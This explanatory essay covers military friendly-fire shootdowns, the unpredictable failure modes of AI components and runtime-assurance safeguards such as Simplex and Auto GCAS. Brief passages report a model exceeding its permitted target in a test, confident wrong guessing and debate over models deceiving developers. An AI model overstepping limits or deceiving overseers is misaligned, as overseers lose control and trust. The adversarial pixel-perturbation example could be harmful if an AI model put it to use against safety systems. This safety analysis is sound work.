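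Accounts differ on the battery's operating mode. In the British account, the crew had a minute to decide, which suggests semi-automatic mode, but this could also mean they had a minute to stop an automatic launch. Hawley links both shootdowns to the Army's use of automatic mode, while Ding leaves the question open. If the system was in semi-automatic mode, requiring a person to approve the launch did not prevent the mistake.

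### The order to get ready

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. This led to the next shootdown, about ten days later. In his 2017 account, Hawley describes it roughly as follows:

1. The batteries left their computers in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The system could select a target but could not fire while the launchers were on standby.
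2. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
3. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
4. The computer already had a target and permission to engage it, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
5. The missile's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile, which did not exist, and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died.

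The safeguard blocked the last step of an automatic launch but did not require anyone to decide whether to fire. Removing the block therefore completed the launch, so a routine order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what that meant in the circumstances. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and doubted that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

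The effect of the order was foreseeable. An analyst using STPA, for example, would ask when "ready" could be unsafe, and an obvious case to check is when the computer has a target in automatic mode. But the commanders introduced the change during a war and had days rather than months to think about it.

It is harder to say whether the false track was a new problem. Ding regards it as relatively unpredictable, and describes how several Patriot radars following the same aircraft at close quarters could create "ghost tracks". If Ding is right, this part of the failure may have been new. Hawley's 2007 report instead described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, which would make the error another example of a problem the Army already knew about.

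In a third incident, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently including this one.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley writes that the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule led to no deaths.

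### USS *Gettysburg*

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, who control much of Yemen. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. As an American F/A-18 approached the carrier to land, the cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The jet's two aviators ejected before the missile hit. The *Gettysburg* then fired at a second F/A-18 about a minute behind the first. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

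The *Gettysburg*, like the *Vincennes*, used Aegis. Its IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment, sometimes showing out-of-date information or failing to match replies to the ship's other tracking data. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been unreliable for weeks. The people on watch did not know the IFF was not working. An intermittent fault is harder to allow for than a complete failure, because a crew may trust the equipment again whenever it seems to recover.

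Other checks were weaker than usual. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was having radar problems. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

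The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given the information he had, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention software. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and too little "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, meaning people speaking up to correct a mistake.

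This was mainly a known failure, because some of the crew knew about the equipment faults. The exact combination was probably new, but nobody needed to predict it. If the people on watch had known that the IFF was down, they could have treated a missing reply as meaningless and looked for other evidence.

### Aircraft lost in 2026

Two more friendly-fire incidents occurred during the American war with Iran. On 2 March 2026, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the incident suspected a Kuwaiti fighter rather than the ground battery that CENTCOM's wording suggests. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters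 Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report that one pilot fired three missiles. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the aircraft as friendly-fire losses without explaining how the mistake happened.

On 4 December, a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that American commanders' preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, and the full investigation was continuing. An unnamed official quoted in IBTimes UK's *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (2026) said such near misses were common there, because American pilots had to fly close to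 enemy drones and missiles to stop them.

These accounts do not show whether either failure was already known, foreseeable or new. If aircraft fired the shots in both incidents, the incidents are also poor evidence about automated ground and ship defences.

### Whether procurement explains the accidents

Ding argues that both normal accident theory and high reliability theory focus on what happens after a military unit receives a system, and neglect decisions made years earlier, when officials write the requirements and a contractor turns them into software.

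The American military has usually bought software through a *waterfall* process, which moves in order from requirements to design, programming, testing and use. Operators often try the system only near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents because displays may be confusing, developers may not learn how crews will really use the system, and faults that operators find may not be fixed.

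According to Ding, strong evidence for the theory would be a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex, and could not have been overcome by better training. Dhahran is Ding's clearest example. The clock error was simple, and the developers misjudged how long crews would run the computer. But the Army could have prevented the disaster without changing the software, because a clear instruction to restart the computer every few hours would have kept the error small.

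The other cases are just as mixed. The table lists what supporters of each theory could point to.

| Case | Decisions during development | Training and command | Unplanned interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Inexact time conversion | No clear limit on running time | Old and new conversions in one program |
| *Vincennes* | No rate-of-climb display | Little practice with Aegis under stress | Track number changed during the engagement |
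| Tornado | Broad classification criteria | Crews taught to trust the label | Silent IFF made a wrong label look right |
| F/A-18, 2003 | All-or-nothing automatic mode | Unclear meaning of "ready" | False track while launchers were on standby |
| *Gettysburg* | IFF software fault | Watch not told that IFF was down | Several sources of information degraded at once |

Ding acknowledges that the conditions for all three theories are often present, but argues that the development process came first and made the operators likely to fail. The F/A-18 case partly supports this. Commanders used standby as a safeguard because automatic mode gave them few other ways to intervene. But they chose the safeguard themselves, and it created a new danger, as Perrow would expect. Hawley, whose work is central to Ding's account of Patriot, also criticises the waterfall process, but he blames short training,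 inexperienced crews and misplaced trust as well. He describes the shootdowns as "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense.

The best objection to Ding's theory is that the waterfall process was too common to explain why particular systems had accidents. Most American military software came from it, including software with good safety records, and other crews used Aegis and Patriot for years without shooting down a friendly aircraft. Ding could correctly reply that a hidden weakness may take years to cause an accident, but showing that procurement explains more than the other theories would still require comparing accident rates between similar systems developed in different ways.

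Ding offers a contrasting example from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run builds programs in short cycles with frequent feedback from users, and when the number of flights overloaded the software, the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users helps developers fix problems quickly. But a scheduling program does not have to distinguish friends from enemies within a minute, and a single success is weak evidence about accident rates.

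Ding's criticism of official investigations is more convincing. The 153-page report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. An inquiry that looks no further than the crew is unlikely to lead to a better display. The Navy's work on Aegis since the *Gettysburg* shootdown could eventually test the theory more fairly, because officers say contractors now correct faults much faster. If misidentifications become rarer on ships whose crews have had no extra training, that would support Ding, but the Navy has made this hard to measure by introducing 15 training initiatives at the same time.

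## Why the failures of AI components are hard to predict

Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, but people had written them, so engineers could read and narrow them. An *AI component* gets its behaviour from training data instead, so nobody can look up the rule it follows. Engineers show it examples and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the examples closely enough.

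Suppose a level crossing uses a camera and a trained network to check that the road is clear before a train arrives. The network reports a clear road while a trailer under a grey tarpaulin is on the rails. This is a failure, but the fault is hard to name. The camera works, the computer ran the program correctly, and the weights are exactly the ones that training produced. Perhaps the training pictures included too few covered trailers, but no document specifies how many would have been enough. Engineers use training because they cannot write a complete specification of what a vehicle looks like in pixels.

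The error is just as hard to find. When the furnace regulator stored 5 degrees for a room at 20, an engineer could find the error by comparing the two numbers. A neural network's internal state, however, is thousands of numbers with no agreed correct values, so people usually notice an error only when they see the output.

The trailer case still fits Avižienis and colleagues' scheme if we count the thin training data as a fault in development. But engineers could apply that label only after the failure, and retraining the network would be a less contained repair than mending a cracked wire. It adjusts weights that the network also uses for other pictures, so it can spoil answers that used to be right. Some AI failures do come from ordinary faults, such as mislabelled pictures, and engineers can state some requirements exactly, such as "keep the signal at stop unless the network reports a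 clear road". An analyst using FMEA could also list "misses a vehicle" as a failure mode, but would mostly be guessing at the possible causes.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Many different rules can fit the same examples. Suppose the training data consist of three pairs, in which 0 gives 0, 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 2. The rule y = x fits them perfectly, and so does:

y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)

The rules y = x and y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) give the same outputs at x = 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 10 the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Testing at 0, 1 and 2 therefore cannot show which rule a component has learned. Under distribution shift, when the component receives inputs unlike its training data, rules that used to agree may give different outputs. For example, a network trained on summer pictures might detect cars partly by their shadows, and nobody would know until it missed cars in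 dull winter light.

The evidence on how badly this affects current models is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models acted as agents in 165 general tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline. When the researchers renamed data fields and changed date formats, most models did almost as well as before. They also did well when tools failed at random 20% of the time. But these are mild changes, and the researchers note that agents meet many others in practice.

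A larger gap appeared with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, it scored 99.9% through connecting software adapted to OpenAI's models but 62.7% through the standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The adapted software may have given the model more help, so the gap is not a clean measurement of distribution shift. Still, a designer who knew only the first score would have greatly overestimated how well the model would do with the standard software.

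### Small changes that flip the answer

Sometimes a tiny change to the input is enough to cause a failure. A very simple network for the crossing might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, add the results, and report a vehicle if the total is above zero. In this example, brightness runs from 0 to 1, each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and the total for one picture of a car is 0.5.

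An attacker now darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. A person would barely see the difference, but the total falls by:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

The new total is −0.5, and the network classifies the road as clear. The same small changes in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.01. Real networks are far more complicated, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way. Researchers call an input designed to cause a mistake an *adversarial input*. The example shows why tests with random noise would hardly ever find one.

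Adversarial inputs need not be tiny changes, and very capable systems can be vulnerable to them. By 2023, researchers had trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. It won by steering play into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged.

Harmless changes of wording can also affect how well language models perform. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". They divided each model's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio varied substantially between models, and the newest models were generally only a little better. The weakness is surprising because the models cope well with a broken tool, and an engineer who tested only for technical faults would have missed it.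 The study did not include deliberate attacks, which would presumably do more damage.

### Wrong answers with no warning

A language model's wrong answer can be as fluent and definite as a right one, because the model produces both by generating likely text. Such an error can therefore be harder to notice than a missing thermometer reading.

Scoring can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducts a point for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the average score only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

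The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses the second kind of scoring in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It also reports a *hallucination rate*, which is:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A model's hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer, instead of, for example, declining to answer, when it fails to give a correct one. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model covered in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

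The rate is easier to interpret next to the number of correct answers. The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is enough to calculate the other figures below, all rounded, for Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
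| Partial or not attempted | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave nine more correct answers than Carbon, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong ones. If a system can pass unanswered questions to a person, Carbon is probably the safer component. If nobody is available to ask, Fable's extra correct answers may be worth having, but the user can't tell which 22 of its roughly 90 definite answers are wrong. A model can also have a low rate without much knowledge. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined most of the questions.

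One remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues did this after every task and checked the replies for *calibration* (how closely the stated confidence matches the success rate) and *discrimination* (how reliably the model gives its successes higher confidence than its failures). A model that succeeds at 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% it fails. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

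### New versions and long tasks

Even a component that engineers know well may change. When a programmer changes one written rule, engineers can trace which other parts of the program use it, but a new version of a model can behave differently on almost any input.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered more questions correctly. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, which means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra also took about half as many steps per task. A company that switched to Astra would have had fewer wrong facts to catch but, in some jobs, slightly worse work.

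Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions by the time it tested the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so that model's rate of 59% does not show that the problem grew again. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), thought that this version solved extremely hard problems but had become bad at working out what the user wanted. That is one person's impression, but a test of difficult problems could easily miss such a change.

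Behaviour can also vary between runs of the same version. An agent's output at each step becomes part of its input at the next, so a small early difference can lead to a different sequence of actions. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, turning off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. The results still varied, for reasons as minor as how a busy server rounds numbers. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that an agent always completes, or always fails, scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Consistency was modest for every model, and newer models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

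Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures become less consistent as tasks get longer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt is from the right answer, and variance is how much the attempts differ from one another. The error of a model that picks the same wrong option 30 times is all bias. If the model picks a different option each time, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

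This share rose with the length of the models' reasoning, or with the number of actions they took, for every model and type of task with a defined right answer. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a higher share of variance, although they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their failures were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though the trend was noisy.

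Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They base this on the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. A blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that variance can dominate even when a model makes hardly any errors, so a high share doesn't show that the model is erratic in any way that matters. The post also objects that the paper ignores models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that such a model would consistently produce an unwanted outcome and would therefore count as biased. That follows from the paper's definition, but most of the tasks had clear right answers and gave a model little reason to deceive anyone. The paper also warns that bias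 could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective.

Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, gives a different explanation for the difference between long and short attempts. A long chain of plausible reasoning can perhaps justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and reveals little about the models. The correlation would still hold, and it may be enough for somebody designing a safeguard, since it suggests that a long task could fail in a different way each time.

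Repetition helps with this kind of error. With o4-mini, averaging the answers from several attempts reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. It did not reduce bias, just as voting among several models does not remove the mistakes they share. Averaging also requires being able to start again, so it can't help after an agent has done something that can't be undone, such as deleting a customer's database.

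### How much has improved

There is a good case that all this exaggerates the problem, because newer models often fail much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. By the 3/p rule, even 300 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, but that would still be a large improvement on 48%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise found that recent models broke far fewer of the airline's rules.

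Confident errors have become less common in some models too. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience but had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% on a revised set of questions, though the revision can hardly account for such a large difference.

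People are also opaque and unpredictable. Nobody can inspect the rule a radar operator uses to identify an aircraft, and the crew of the *Vincennes* sincerely reported that a climbing airliner was descending. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although nobody can fully explain what their networks have learned. It would be unreasonable to require a machine to be more transparent than the person it replaces if the machine has the better record. But employers know from long experience when people make mistakes, so they limit shifts and rehearse emergencies. Experience with a model may no longer apply after its next update, and every copy of the model can have the same weakness.

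*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, listed five problems with machine learning. The tools for understanding neural networks have changed since then.

| Problem in 2016 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Operators do not fully understand what a network has learned | Yes, for large networks |
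| Nobody can formally prove how a network will behave | Not for small networks and exactly stated properties |
| Behaviour is hard to predict | Yes, though models fail less often |
| Methods for interpreting networks are crude | Partly |
| Systems are tightly coupled, often around one opaque network | Depends on the design |

For the simple crossing network, a proof takes one line. If no pixel changes by more than e, the total cannot change by more than 10,000 × 0.01 × e, or 100e. The picture of the car has a total of 0.5, so no change smaller than 0.005 per pixel can change the network's answer.

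Proofs about real networks are harder because each artificial neuron typically switches between two states. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, a number with 91 digits, so a proof has to rule out the dangerous ones without checking them individually. In 2017, a team at Stanford proved some properties of networks of that size in ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The team also found inputs that violated other properties. For some image networks with millions of weights, later tools can prove that no small change to a given picture will change the network's answer.

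The ACAS Xu networks suited formal proof because people could write exact rules about their inputs, which were a few numbers such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Nobody can write such a rule for "a vehicle is on the crossing", and a proof about small changes to a picture of a car would not cover a trailer under a tarpaulin.

Interpretability research has also advanced. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a language model reached its answers, and found that it chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. But understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took them hours, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. Such work can explain some failures afterwards and suggest where to look for others, but it is still far from providing a list of failure modes.

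### How often, and how predictably

A component's failure rate and the predictability of its failures are separate properties, and a safety design needs both. Suppose the railway can choose between two networks for its crossing. Network A misses one in 100 vehicles on the rails, and only in fog. Network B misses one in 1,000, and nobody can predict when.

On its own, B is ten times better. But engineers can add a fog sensor to A and make trains slow to a crawl whenever the sensor detects fog. If the sensor detects 99% of the fog in which A would miss a vehicle, the chance that a vehicle goes unnoticed at full speed is:

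0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

System A, which has the worse network, now misses one vehicle in 10,000, a tenth of B's rate. In the terms used for standby spares, coverage is 99% for A's failures and zero for B's, because nothing indicates when a backup should take over from B's network.

The failure rate still matters. If the crossing were foggy half the time, trains would run very slowly half the time, and the railway would probably remove the sensor. If B missed only one vehicle in a billion, nobody would need to know when it would miss one, although no practical test could confirm a rate that low.

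A's advantage also depends on the engineers being right that its misses happen in fog. Suppose that one in ten of them happens in clear weather, for some reason that never came up in testing. The sensor does not help with those, and the system's chance of missing a vehicle rises to about 0.0011, slightly higher than B's.

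## Building safeguards around an AI component

A fog sensor can make a poor neural network safe at a level crossing, but only if the engineers know that the network fails in fog. They know much less about how most AI components fail. *Runtime assurance* protects a system without requiring engineers to predict the AI's mistakes. A separate component monitors the state of the whole system and switches control to a simple backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

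The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) adapted it for larger systems. It has four elements:

- An *advanced controller*, such as a neural network, normally runs the system. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- A *runtime monitor* tracks the system's state, for example its position and speed.
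- A *switching rule* determines when the backup takes over.
- A *backup controller* is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

The backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. It doesn't have to do the AI's job. For example, if a learned controller has to merge into heavy traffic, its backup may only need to brake.

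The switching rule has to act before anything has gone visibly wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The system switches to the backup at the edge of that region.

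### When to brake

Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The backup can brake at 5 m/s², but the brakes take half a second to respond. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the vehicle needs this distance to stop:

vt + v²/2a

| Road surface | Metres travelled during the delay | Metres travelled while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
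| Dry | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Slippery, with half the braking | 10 | 80 | 90 |

On a dry road, the monitor has to switch to the backup by the time the lorry is 50 metres away. If it checks ten times a second, it should allow another 2 metres, because the vehicle travels that far between checks. On a slippery road, it has to switch at 90 metres. A monitor designed for a dry road will switch only at 50 metres, and the vehicle will hit the lorry at about 14 m/s.

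The calculation doesn't depend on why the AI failed to brake. The AI may have mistaken the lorry for a bridge, or been confused by a pattern of shadows that no engineer would have thought of. Engineers do need to know how well the vehicle brakes, how slippery the road can get and how far ahead the monitor can detect obstacles. They still need foresight, but about the limits of safe operation instead of the AI's failures. This is often much easier, because only a few quantities matter and engineers can measure them on a test track. They can still get these quantities wrong, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model used to derive it.

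A monitor that always assumed the worst surface would brake 40 metres too early on a dry road. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety filters added to a finished network are often too cautious, and proposes training the network and the filter's settings together. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring false alarms and completed tasks as well as safety, since a vehicle that keeps stopping unnecessarily is of little use.

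The same paper warns that a filter can fail together with the AI if both rely on the same corrupted camera or map. If low sun blinds the only camera, the AI won't detect the lorry and the filter can't measure its distance. A radar would give the filter a separate source of information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also argues for combining different algorithms or sensors, because ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share.

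A monitor is harder to build when its task is as difficult as the AI component's. At the level crossing, the monitor would have to detect whether a vehicle is on the rails, which is the network's own task. Engineers can sometimes give the monitor a simpler task. For example, a laser scanner that detects any solid object above a certain height doesn't have to recognise a trailer under a tarpaulin as a vehicle.

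Runtime assurance is especially attractive for software that changes often. Each update restarts the AI's test record, but the monitor and backup can stay the same. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this the architecture's main promise, but argues that a widely used method of certifying such systems breaks it. For example, engineers could measure how often the monitor misses a hazard while the current AI is driving, but the next version might take the vehicle into situations where the monitor misses more.

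Experiments have been encouraging. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, used Simplex to keep a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults and when a network trained by imitation controlled it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the backup in advance. Their system accepts a command only if it can confirm that a safe plan will still be available afterwards. Otherwise it follows the last plan that passed the check. In simulations, this prevented collisions among groups of F-16 fighters, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. But researchers choose the faults and the model in such experiments, so the results are weaker evidence about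 conditions that nobody thought to include.

### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on fighter aircraft since 2014, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in a tight turn, or lose their sense of which way is up, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

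The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the system takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear. The pilot can override it. One of Air Combat Command's requirements is that the system activate only when necessary, presumably because pilots would not accept one that kept interrupting them.

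In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page with material from around 2019, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Both organisations helped develop Auto GCAS, and a count of saves doesn't show how many crashes it failed to prevent. The record is still impressive, and the system doesn't have to determine why a pilot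 isn't pulling up in order to work.

Other forces also plan to install Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on two types of jet. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will get it soon. Taiwan expects to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

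Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation of Auto GCAS after an F-16V without it disappeared off the coast in January 2026. But the air force later said that a computer failure could have caused the crash. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) had warned that Auto GCAS cannot act if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because it relies on that computer's data. If so, the fault that caused the crash could also have disabled Auto GCAS, had it been installed.

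Auto GCAS addresses an unusually favourable problem because the terrain is fixed and mapped, engineers can define the hazard exactly, and one manoeuvre nearly always works.

### When to distrust the answer

Many AI components, such as a network that reads X-rays, have nothing like a stopping distance to monitor. Engineers can instead try to identify the cases in which the component's answer is least trustworthy and pass them to a person or a simpler system.

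One safeguard is *out-of-distribution detection*, which flags inputs unlike the training data. A detector scores each input by how unusual it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. If engineers set the threshold to flag 5% of a large sample of familiar inputs, the detector will flag about 5% of similar inputs in use. But they have no such guarantee about how many unfamiliar inputs it will catch unless they can describe those inputs in advance.

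In 2023 results from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, the better detectors ranked an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one about 95% of the time when the two were very different, but only about 80% of the time when they were similar. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. If 10 pictures in 10,000 are unfamiliar, it will flag 9 or 10 of those and about 500 familiar ones.

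*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves mathematically that under several conditions no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. The simplest obstacle is overlap, where the same picture could come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source, so no detector can be right in both cases.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that removing the overlap doesn't always help. Suppose the familiar examples are 2, 4 and 6, and the unfamiliar inputs might be either odd numbers or numbers above 6. A detector that accepts everything from 2 to 6 will work if the unfamiliar inputs are numbers above 6, but will wrongly accept 3 and 5 if they are odd numbers. Engineers can't tell from the examples which case the detector will meet. Both papers identify conditions under which detection is possible. Engineers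 have a better chance of catching unfamiliar inputs if they can narrow down the kinds that might occur, which again requires some foresight.

A component can also *abstain*, meaning it gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The best threshold depends on the consequences of abstaining and of answering wrongly. If asking a person takes two minutes and a wrong answer wastes 100, the component should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 2%. Engineers can set a threshold and then test it. By the 3/p rule, if 300 answers above the threshold contain no mistakes, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong, provided that later cases resemble the tested ones.

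Abstaining when unsure can make the answers a component does give much more accurate. In the Artificial Analysis results given earlier, about 92% of Gemini 4 Carbon's definite answers were right, compared with about 76% for Claude Fable 5.1, which abstained much less often. But abstention doesn't help when a component is confident in a wrong answer, and someone must be available to handle the cases it hands over. Waymo's remote staff were overloaded when hundreds of cars sent queries about dark traffic lights at once.

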